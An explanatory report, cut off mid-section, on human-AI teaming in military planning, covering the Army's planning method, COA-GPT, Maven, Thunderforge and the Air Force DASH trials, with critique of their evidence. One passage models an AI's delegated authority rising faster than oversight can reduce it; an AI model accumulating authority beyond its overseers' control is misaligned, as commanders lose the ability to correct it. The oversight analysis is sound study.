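# Human-AI Teams in Military Planning and the Problem of Testing Them

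## What is a human-AI team in military planning?

Military planning is deciding how a force will accomplish a task, including which units go where, when, and with what supplies, and what they do if the enemy disrupts the plan. Traditionally, a commander and a staff of specialist officers do this work together. Armed forces now also use AI systems for parts of it, from summarising intelligence reports to drafting whole plans. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a plan or a decision.

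"Team" is a technical term here. Researchers who study teams use it only for groups whose members depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), part of a review for the US Air Force, adds that a team's performance can't be calculated by summing the performances of its members. This accounts for much of the difficulty of testing human-AI teams.

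### How a staff makes a plan

The US Army plans operations with a seven-step method called the military decisionmaking process. An older Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists the same steps in the same order, and *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) shows that the Army still trains its staffs in the method. The details below come from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for junior leaders, *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), but the operation is invented. A battalion of some 600 soldiers must capture a road bridge intact by dawn on Thursday so that a division can follow it across the river.

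The work begins when the headquarters receives its mission. The executive officer, who runs the staff, works out how many hours the headquarters has and how long each step may take, while others collect maps and the division's orders. The commander immediately sends the companies a warning order so they can start moving and scouting before a plan exists.

In mission analysis, the staff defines the problem. Officers read the division's order for the tasks it states (take the bridge) and the tasks it implies (clear the village on the near bank). They study the enemy, the ground, the weather and the civilians in the area, and write down their assumptions, for instance that the enemy has not yet wired the bridge with explosives. The commander then issues the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that subordinates follow when circumstances change. The staff also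 sets the criteria for judging plans at this point, before drafting any, so that it doesn't choose criteria to favour a particular plan.

The staff next develops courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans. Suppose it thinks of three: attack down the road at night, send a company across upstream in boats to take the far end first, or shell the defenders for a day and then walk over. The Center for Army Lessons Learned tells staffs to check that each COA is feasible in the time available, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable to the commander's intent, complete, and really different from the others. The shelling plan fails because it would probably wreck the bridge. The Center also warns against the common shortcut of developing one good COA and adding others that aren't serious options.

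The staff then wargames the two remaining COAs, talking through the action, reaction and counteraction in each. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. In the boat plan, the company lands at two in the morning, the enemy sends its reserve to the landing site, and the battalion shells the only road the reserve can use. Somebody then notices that the guns cannot reach that road unless they move by midnight. Wargaming is meant to find problems like this one and to identify when the commander will have to make decisions. Officers should not defend a COA just because they wrote it, and they compare the COAs only after wargaming each one.

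After that the staff compares the COAs against the criteria, the commander approves one, and the staff turns it into an operation order.

Real staffs often do this badly. The Center reported in 2015 that trainers had seen units lose much of their ability to plan in detail over the previous decade, that hurried units skip steps, and that early errors grow as planning goes on. In *War-Gaming*, Army captain Schuler calls wargaming the least understood step and says the Army seldom practises it. So any comparison with people planning without AI depends a good deal on which people are planning.

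The Center acknowledges that no plan can predict how the enemy or the civilians will behave, and it puts great value on what the staff learns while planning. Officers who argue their way through the boat plan learn why the guns must move at midnight, which they may not learn if they get the same plan from software in four minutes.

### Tactical, operational and strategic planning

Capturing the bridge is a tactical problem because it concerns a single fight. Operational planners arrange many fights into a campaign, deciding whether and where to cross the river and which division gets fuel first. Strategic planning concerns what the war, or the threat of one, is meant to achieve and what the country will commit to it. The U.S. Army's main operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), measures success at the two higher levels by what battles contribute to a major operation or campaign. A battalion can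 therefore carry out an excellent plan to capture a bridge that the campaign did not need.

Feedback on the quality of a plan is scarcer and slower at higher levels of planning. A battalion soon knows whether it holds a bridge, and a training centre can stage similar attacks many times with different staffs. Whether crossing there shortened the campaign may take months to emerge, and weather, allies and enemy mistakes also affect the result. At the strategic level there may be one case in a generation, and nobody can rerun it with a different plan. If the aim was to deter an attack and no attack came, the strategy may have worked, or the adversary may never have intended to attack. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* says of operations in general that the chaos of war makes discerning cause and effect "difficult, impossible, or delayed."

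Even quick feedback can be misleading. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory gives the example of a vision system that confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike. That building also happens to contain enemy fighters, so the mission succeeds and the operators may never learn of the error. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence of a good plan, but there is little other evidence at the strategic level.

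### How people and software divide the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted what automation can do into four functions. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can combine a high level of one with a low level of another. Applied to the bridge, the scheme looks like this:

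| Function | Question for the staff | Mostly people | Mostly software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | What is at the river? | Scouts report by radio and a clerk plots the reports | Software directs drones and sorts their images |
| Information analysis | What do the reports mean? | The intelligence officer estimates where the enemy reserve is | Software estimates the position and attaches a probability |
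| Decision and action selection | Road or boats? | The staff proposes COAs and the commander chooses | Software ranks the COAs and the commander accepts or rejects the top one |
| Action implementation | Who gets what orders? | Officers write and send the order | Software sends orders and assigns trucks on approval |

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. It mainly performs the functions in the first three rows. The scheme is a better guide than a single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" because it makes people ask which function they are handing over. The National Academies committee similarly treats the word "autonomy" as incomplete until one specifies from whom, and to do what.

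The rows affect each other, though. If the software filters out a scout's report of explosives under the bridge, the commander still chooses freely between road and boats, but without knowing about the explosives. An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools, memory and a goal, and chooses its own steps towards that goal. It may search, analyse and recommend in a single run, so the staff sees only the final result. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work. They therefore made the effect on human performance the main test of a design, and the reliability of the automation one of the secondary tests.

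The phrase "human in the loop" therefore conveys little, because it places a person somewhere in the process without specifying how much that person decides. It applies when the battalion commander has two hours, sees both COAs with their assumptions, and has a staff that has wargamed them. It also applies when the same commander sees one recommended COA on a screen and has ninety seconds to object. In the second case, the software has made most of the decision, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any) may keep the commander from objecting.

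A NATO working group tried to define the conditions for meaningful human control. According to the National Academies committee, Boardman and Butcher concluded in 2019 that the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. The commander with ninety seconds lacks the time and probably the understanding, and even the commander with two hours may be unable to make those predictions. Prediction is the hardest of these conditions to meet with current AI models, and more planning time does not guarantee it.

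### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers object to calling software a team member. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the appealing image of a perfect teammate risks leaving users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the software serves its users' goals and the users stay in control. On this view, responsibility stays with the people who use the tool, and calling it a teammate makes that less clear.

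The National Academies committee considered this objection and kept the metaphor. Its members admitted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but thought it useful to spell out what a good one would have to do. They noted that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so a team member need not be human, and a search dog need not search the way a person would. Their main argument was that more capable software creates interdependence, and with it a need for coordination. A soldier relies heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these do not adjust to what the soldier is doing, and nobody has to coordinate with them. The committee also denied that a teammate must have equal authority or responsibility, and it reported general agreement among researchers that a human should be in charge.

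Neither side wants the software to be accountable for the plan, and legal responsibility is a separate matter from what people call the software. The two sides still disagree about design, specifically whether calling the software a teammate leads users to expect too much of it or avoiding the word leads engineers to neglect coordination.

Definitions do not settle whether an AI system is a teammate or a tool. In the Brookings commentary, Obenauer Motley cites one set of criteria under which teammates pursue the same goals as their human partners, affect the current state of things and coordinate their actions with others. Tools "handle inputs, not goals" and need direct instruction. By this standard, a route calculator is clearly a tool, but an AI agent told to find a way of taking the bridge intact is not, since it starts from a goal and picks its own steps. Yet the staff may use the agent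 just as they use the route calculator, reading its output and then discarding it.

The teammate idea becomes more demanding once the AI's authority can change during the work. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, want the AI to be an "adaptive teammate", and they wrote a set of equations for how such a partnership might evolve. One of them governs the authority that the human delegates. With the values they chose for a hypothetical case, it reads:

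rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In the simulated case, an officer and an AI system spend an hour weighing the expected civilian harm of a cyberattack on a city's air defences against its military advantage. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The awareness and uncertainty terms cancel exactly (each is 0.0875), so the AI's authority begins to rise at 0.18 per unit of time, and uncertainty alone is too weak to stop it. Trust later collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the AI's authority. The balance between advantage and harm is favourable for only 44% of the hour, and the strike has to wait. The numbers are assumptions, so the result is not evidence about real staffs. It does show that saying the AI's authority will adapt gives no real assurance until someone states the rule and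 its weights.

### Verification, validation, and testing and evaluation

Engineers use these terms with more care than most people do, and the differences matter for planning software.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose the battalion's software must never route a vehicle over a bridge too weak to carry it. A tester can generate thousands of maps and vehicles, run the software on all of them, and look for violations.

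Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The same software could obey the weight rule, and so pass verification, but still fail validation because it offers the staff three slight variations on the night attack down the road. A staff choosing between COAs needs options that really differ, even though the requirements didn't say so.

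Testing and evaluation means producing data about a system under stated conditions and judging those data against criteria. For the bridge, an army might have forty staffs plan the same crossing, half of them with the software, and ask experienced officers to score the plans without knowing which staffs had it. Collecting the scores is the testing, and deciding whether the difference between the two groups justifies fielding the software (putting it into operational use) is the evaluation. Testing and evaluation can supply the evidence for both of the other checks.

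The stated conditions matter because a machine can have high average accuracy and still always fail in some conditions. Obenauer Motley describes a machine that is 90% accurate across all its tests but fails every time visibility is poor, so the useful figure for an attack at night in fog is zero.

Testers of a human-AI team must also decide what to test. Obenauer Motley points out that results for each member separately do not extrapolate to the team, because people and machines may behave differently when they interact. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a study of testing for the US Air Force, accordingly judges a human-AI system by how well the people using it do their tasks. As a basic measure of success, it suggests that the combination should beat the human alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the combination. These are three different tests.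 With a new release of the battalion's software, the staff could plan better than with the last release but still worse than with a paper map. The study also notes that early AI models often perform worse than the systems they are meant to replace.

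## How do AI systems draft military plans, and where are they used?

Much of the newer software that drafts courses of action (COAs) relies on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The model starts with some text, called the prompt, and repeatedly predicts the next fragment and adds it to the end. The same model can write a recipe or an operation order, so to get a military plan, engineers put military material in the prompt and add ordinary software that turns the output into something a staff or a simulator can use.

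### How COA-GPT produces a plan

COA-GPT, an experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the easiest example to follow because the paper includes its prompts (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024, *COA-GPT*). It used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The first part of the prompt stays the same for every mission. It describes the model's task (helping a commander develop courses of action), gives a few sentences of doctrine on forms of attack and defence, and lists the only two orders a plan may contain. A unit can move to a map coordinate and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can engage a specific enemy unit. The second part describes the mission. In the published test, friendly forces had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The prompt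 included the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides.

The model then writes its plan in a fixed format with labelled fields, so that other software can read it. The plan has a name, a short overview and one order for every friendly unit. The overview has to explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, which are almost the same tests that the Army sets its human staffs. But the model writes this explanation along with the plan, so it isn't an independent check. Because the format is fixed, a program can reject a plan that leaves a unit without orders or uses an order that doesn't exist. Even the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich put in the prompt contains an order, a plain move, that is missing from their list of permitted ones.

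Another program draws the plan as arrows on a map. The commander types comments in ordinary English, and the model writes a new version. Once the commander approves a version, a simulator runs it several times and counts the losses. The first draft takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes. Because the simulation comes last, its results improve the plan only if a person acts on them.

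### What the COA-GPT test showed

The simulator was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. Most of the enemy force moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came into range. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or pulled back across a bridge. For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each ten times.

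Without human comments, the text-only version outscored earlier AI systems on average, and a version that also received a map image roughly matched them. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the others could issue new orders throughout the battle.

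Goecks and Waytowich wrote the human comments in advance and applied the same two to every plan. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to one bridge and the other ground units, in two groups, towards the enemy's two artillery units. These comments already contained most of a plan, so the improvement that followed shows that the model could follow tactical instructions, but not whether it could have thought of them itself.

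The scenario was also easier than the battalion's problem at the bridge. The software knew where every enemy unit was, while a real staff spends much of mission analysis trying to find this out. The enemy commander had no strategy to adapt. Goecks and Waytowich called this opposition simplistic and planned to replace it with one that has its own intentions.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against relying too much on numbers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, recalls the Vietnam War, when American headquarters measured progress by counting enemy dead and units inflated the count to please their superiors. COA-GPT's scoring is open to this objection. It weights destroying an enemy unit and losing a friendly one equally, and Goecks and Waytowich list no points for taking the objective, which was the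 purpose of the attack.

### Rules, optimisation and language models

Software handled parts of military planning long before language models existed. A rule-based planner applies instructions that experts wrote in advance, such as "if the bridge cannot carry a tank, send the tanks another way". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems contained expert rules in the 1980s and could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators activated that mode. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the system will do, but the rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

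Optimisation suits problems with many interlocking assignments. The US air tasking cycle, which produces the schedule for a day of air missions, is a good example. Planners match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews and refuelling tankers, and the cycle takes 72 hours. An optimiser treats a simple version of this as arithmetic:

total cost = sum, over every aircraft and target, of cost(aircraft, target) × assigned(aircraft, target)

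"Assigned" is 1 if the aircraft goes to that target and 0 if it does not. The program looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost, subject to constraints such as one aircraft per target. Suppose aircraft A has a cost of 4 against a radar and 7 against a depot, while aircraft B has costs of 5 and 12. Choosing the lowest-cost pairing first sends A to the radar and B to the depot, for a total of 16. Swapping the targets reduces the total to 12. A person can easily spot the better assignment with two aircraft but not with several hundred. At that scale, an optimiser can often prove that no lower-cost assignment exists.

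The proof holds only for the costs and constraints that someone entered. A language model can work from an order written in prose, so nobody has to turn the commander's intent into numbers first, but its plan is not guaranteed to obey the constraints. It is also quicker to set up than software that learns by trial and error. The strongest earlier system that Goecks and Waytowich compared with COA-GPT needed 112,000 simulated battles to master one scenario, while COA-GPT could handle a new map without retraining.

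Newer designs try to combine these strengths. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner made of several AI agents that applies limits on space, resources and coordination while drafting each plan. The planner then runs the plan in a demanding simulation and uses the measured results as feedback, whereas COA-GPT relied on a person for feedback. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) criticizes earlier work for concentrating mostly on the AI and the simulator and neglecting the step-by-step procedures that staffs follow.

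### How much of the work is drafting a COA?

The US Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, begun in 2022, divides command and control (C2), the work of directing forces, into 52 decisions and lists the information needed for each. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that 13 of these belong to battle management, including generating courses of action. This step comes after deciding whether an object should become a target and choosing the best weapon for it, and involves working out the actions needed to carry out the attack.

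The Transformational Model is better understood as a map of decisions than as an AI model, though its name causes some confusion and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* calls it "an Air Force-developed AI". The Air Force hopes to buy a small, separate program for each decision. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas, each testing tools for a different decision, and the third dealt with courses of action (COAs).

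A COA in this setting includes both a route and the support it needs. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gives the example of a bomber that can approach from several directions. Each approach carries different risks and needs different help from tankers, surveillance, cyber units and aircraft that suppress air defences. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said that generating COAs was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". The same interview describes a possible later arrangement in which the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and the person makes "some final decisions", a role much like that of the battalion commander with ninety seconds to object.

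### What an AI agent adds

COA-GPT followed a sequence of steps fixed by its designers, whereas an AI agent works out the steps as it goes. Since a language model only produces text, engineers give it a list of tools and a way to request them. To get the battalion's fuel level, for example, the model writes a request in the right format, and an ordinary program looks up the answer and adds it to the text the model is continuing. The agent repeats this process until it has a plan to present.

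Memory works in a similar way. The agent saves notes at the end of a session, and the software puts the relevant ones back into the prompt next time. On Wednesday, the agent may still have a note that the commander rejected the boat plan on Tuesday, but it may also have an outdated note about the enemy reserve. An agent can also delegate by writing prompts for other agents, such as one that plays the enemy and one that checks the ammunition. It may get back only their conclusions. The whole sequence of searches, requests and delegated tasks is called the agent's trajectory.

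Bob Stephenson, who directs requirements and resources at the US military headquarters for the Pacific, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) that his headquarters wants AI agents to work through planning questions at scale when the answers affect each other. Sending a ship to launch a missile, for example, raises questions about fuel for the journey, refuelling afterwards, reloading, and the condition of both launcher and weapon.

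All this requires the agent to have access to the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider that a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because much of the information is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that even in the Air Force's COA trial, the vendor with the best results had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative material before giving the problem to its tool.

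### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the most widely used of the American systems. It began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Palantir now supplies it as a platform that combines imagery, intelligence reports, unit positions and logistics data on one map. Computer vision marks possible targets. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike each one and generates COAs that cover the direction of attack and the munitions, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders click on the option they want. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that, for artillery, the software sends the fire orders to the guns once a person approves.

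A "course of action" in Maven is usually a way of hitting one target. This is much narrower than a plan for crossing a river, so figures about Maven's speed do not apply to planning in general. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would like similar software to plan ammunition deliveries and the air tasking cycle, but they say the solutions they propose do not yet exist.

Maven later gained a language model that lets people question it in ordinary sentences. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude filled this role. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the company's limits on Claude's use, and the government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The Marine Corps said in March that it would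 not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pacific headquarters hurried to make its own tools independent of any one model. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. The model inside a planning system can therefore change while the system's name and interface stay the same.

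Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military was using Maven in every combatant command (the headquarters that run its forces by region or function) when the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make it a permanent programme with a stable budget. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Many of them presumably use it to look at a shared map, so the figure does not show how many use it for planning.

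### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is closer to the planning that staffs do before a campaign. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a prototype contract for it with Scale AI in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Anduril would contribute its Lattice software and Microsoft a language model, and that the military headquarters for the Pacific and Europe would be the first users. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, allocating resources across a theatre of war, and strategic assessment. The announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". Human planners are supposed to supervise the agents and make the decisions.

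Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Pacific headquarters planned to try Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which its staff faces a simulated enemy. By October 2026, the trade press described the system as deployed at both headquarters. Public sources do not seem to show how many planners use it or whether any real campaign plan has depended on it.

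The best-known figure about Thunderforge comes from its vendor, Scale AI, whose advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an item about the same marketing material, reports more narrowly that teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is one of seven steps in the Army's method, so a 36% saving on that step alone would shorten the whole process by less than 36%. The summary attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own figure, and Stanley's statement to Congress gives time savings for targeting but none for Thunderforge. The 36% figure is best treated as a sales claim until the study is released.

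Even so, in May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract, five times the size of an earlier deal, for sifting data and assisting decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Staff using COA-GPT gave it a mission and asked for a plan, whereas Agent Network can alert a commander to a development and suggest responses before anyone asks. According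 to the announcement, the agents do not select or strike targets themselves, and commanders make every decision. The department also promises testing and oversight.

The announcement gives no number of users and no example of a plan. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had said nothing about their status. So "launched" may mean much less for Agent Network than it does for Maven.

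Agents are already common elsewhere in the Pentagon. Stanley counted more than 60,000 on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, although his examples were about looking up laws and regulations. Since August the platform has also offered a version of ChatGPT, which Richards and Arrington expect staffs to use for planning and logistics documents. Some officers probably use chatbots like this to help write military plans, without a dedicated planning system. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

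### Planning systems outside the United States

NATO has its own version of Maven. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, for both real missions and exercises. It can work with different models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO used it to automate the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. This use is documented, but it helped run an exercise rather than draft the alliance's own COAs. In March, a NATO admiral told Janes that the headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had the system and that Norfolk in Virginia would start to receive it in April or May. In August, NATO still described extending it to all subordinate headquarters as a future step.

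Henley reports that British and Canadian operators used software that generates courses of action (COAs) alongside Americans in a simulated battle, during the Air Force's trial in Las Vegas. Their participation shows that both countries are interested in such software, but not that either has fielded it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite detailed accounts by journalists and researchers of how Ukraine and Israel have adopted AI systems. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender gather and sort intelligence from many sources, usually to support decisions about targets. In the four-part scheme for dividing work between people and software, this is mostly acquiring and analysing information, so the systems' wartime use is not evidence that either army lets software write its courses of action. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report only experiments by China, at both the tactical and strategic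 levels.

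## Do human-AI teams plan better than people alone?

Human-AI teams usually plan faster than people alone, but whether they plan better is much less certain. In the best-known military trials, run by the US Air Force, software proposed options in seconds while people took a quarter of an hour or more. The Air Force has published quality scores for people and for software, but apparently none for plans that the two made together.

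### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, developers spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for part of battle management. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign their tasks, try the software in a simulated battle. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's public affairs writer, Deb Henley, or from officers who helped run the trials. There does not seem to be a public technical report to check them against.

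DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold when people had the tools. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Of these results, only the decision time is for people and software together.

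According to Breaking Defense, the staff first worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews use the tools first would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the AI.

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, crews chose the best available weapon to destroy a target that had already been identified. Developers watched crews work without software and then built tools for them. At the end, crews with the tools competed against crews without them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the trials, said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But some of the software's ten weren't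 viable. Claude's example was an infrared-guided weapon proposed in cloudy weather. Clouds can keep the weapon's sensor from detecting the target, and someone who didn't think to check the weather could miss the problem.

The other figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile with these. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel Ohlund, who led the project, put the gain at sixteen-fold. An airman in the same article recalled that the process took about ten minutes without the tools. Ohlund also reported thirty times as many options, compared with about three times as many by the general's numbers. Differences in the tools and in how they were timed might account for these discrepancies, but the published accounts don't explain them.

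Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew can't read that many, so it relies on the software to rank the best ones at the top. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the projected figure after one change to the algorithm was more than 90%.

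In DASH 2, the software could also suggest options that an air battle manager would not have thought of, a benefit that these numbers don't measure. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, and one sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The people in the comparison were therefore working partly outside their training.

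### What the 97% in DASH 3 means

DASH 3, in September 2025, required courses of action that included a route, timing, fuel and supporting forces. Six companies and a military team built tools, and the operators were American, Canadian and British. The software took less than a minute. Henley reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's. This is the most striking result in the series, but Ohlund himself attached several caveats to it.

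The 97% is the score of the best of several tools. The Air Force has not published the average tool's score or the best crew's. Picking the top scorer after the test tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools all had a true validity of 80%, and judges scored 30 options from each, the luckiest would score nearly 90%. That much luck can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it could make a typical tool look better than it is.

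The winning tool also worked from data that its developer had cleaned up. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people had to remember what they had read, and often forgot it under pressure. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat the clean-up whenever the information changed, and the one-minute figure does not include the time for that work.

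The test was harder on the people in other ways too. They had an hour to solve problems that crossed air, space, sea and cyber operations, although most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though SIGNAL Media reports that the group also included senior operators. The organisers deliberately kept everyone under stress. They used unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data because approval to put new software on classified networks might have taken months. Some of these conditions were fair, since real staffs also face pressure and unfamiliar problems. But 48% is not a good estimate of how often an experienced staff produces a workable plan in its own field.

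The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The 97% figure therefore doesn't establish that the newer tools would have avoided the cloud-related infrared mistake in DASH 2. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, but a plan without invented facts can still fail because it leaves out a relevant one.

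The biggest gap in the published account is who judged the plans and how. Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither it nor Henley says who the judges were, what they counted as "viable", or whether they knew which plans were machine-made. Judges who know may go easier on software they hope to buy, or harder on software they distrust. Even without labels, judges could probably recognise a machine-made plan by its neat formatting and complete fields, so a blind test would need someone to put all the plans into the same format first. The scoring could also have favoured the developers. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that his team taught the developers about the requirements and expected outputs in several sessions beforehand. If the judges scored plans against those outputs, the developers knew roughly what would score well, and it is unclear whether the operators had the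 same lessons.

DASH 3 supports the claim that at least one tool, with clean data and a well-defined problem, produced acceptable options much more often than hurried people working outside their specialty. That would be useful in a headquarters that suddenly faces an unfamiliar problem. However, Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### The 2026 experiments

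The next event, in May 2026, combined the three decisions. The Air Force named it MASH, adding "Multi" to the front of the old title. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces to make a COA. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation used tools from three different teams, linked by government software. This is closer to real planning than the 2025 trials were, because an error in the first tool can carry through to the final plan.

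Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and completed five or six with the tool. This compares people alone with people using software, which is the right comparison for a staff deciding whether to use the tool. But it is one crew's recollection, and the crew had another week of experience by the second measurement. Henley also reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week, but gives no numbers. The operators used the tools and served as expert evaluators, while developers sitting directly behind them made changes at their request. This is a good way to improve software, but an independent assessment needs judges who did not help build it. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and the early trends resembled the previous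 results.

In July 2026 the Air Force held another DASH to build tools that recommend actions against targets and generate COAs quickly, according to Henley's photo caption. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says software measured the crews in real time, in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools, but gives none of the measurements. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those are more like the problems commanders face, but they will make a figure such as "97% valid" harder to define.

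### Why a trial needs three arms

Testers call each condition that they compare an arm. A trial of a human-AI team needs three of them, with people alone, the AI alone, and the two together all working on the same problems. The scores then answer two separate questions:

augmentation = team's score − people's score

synergy = team's score − the higher of the people's score and the AI's score

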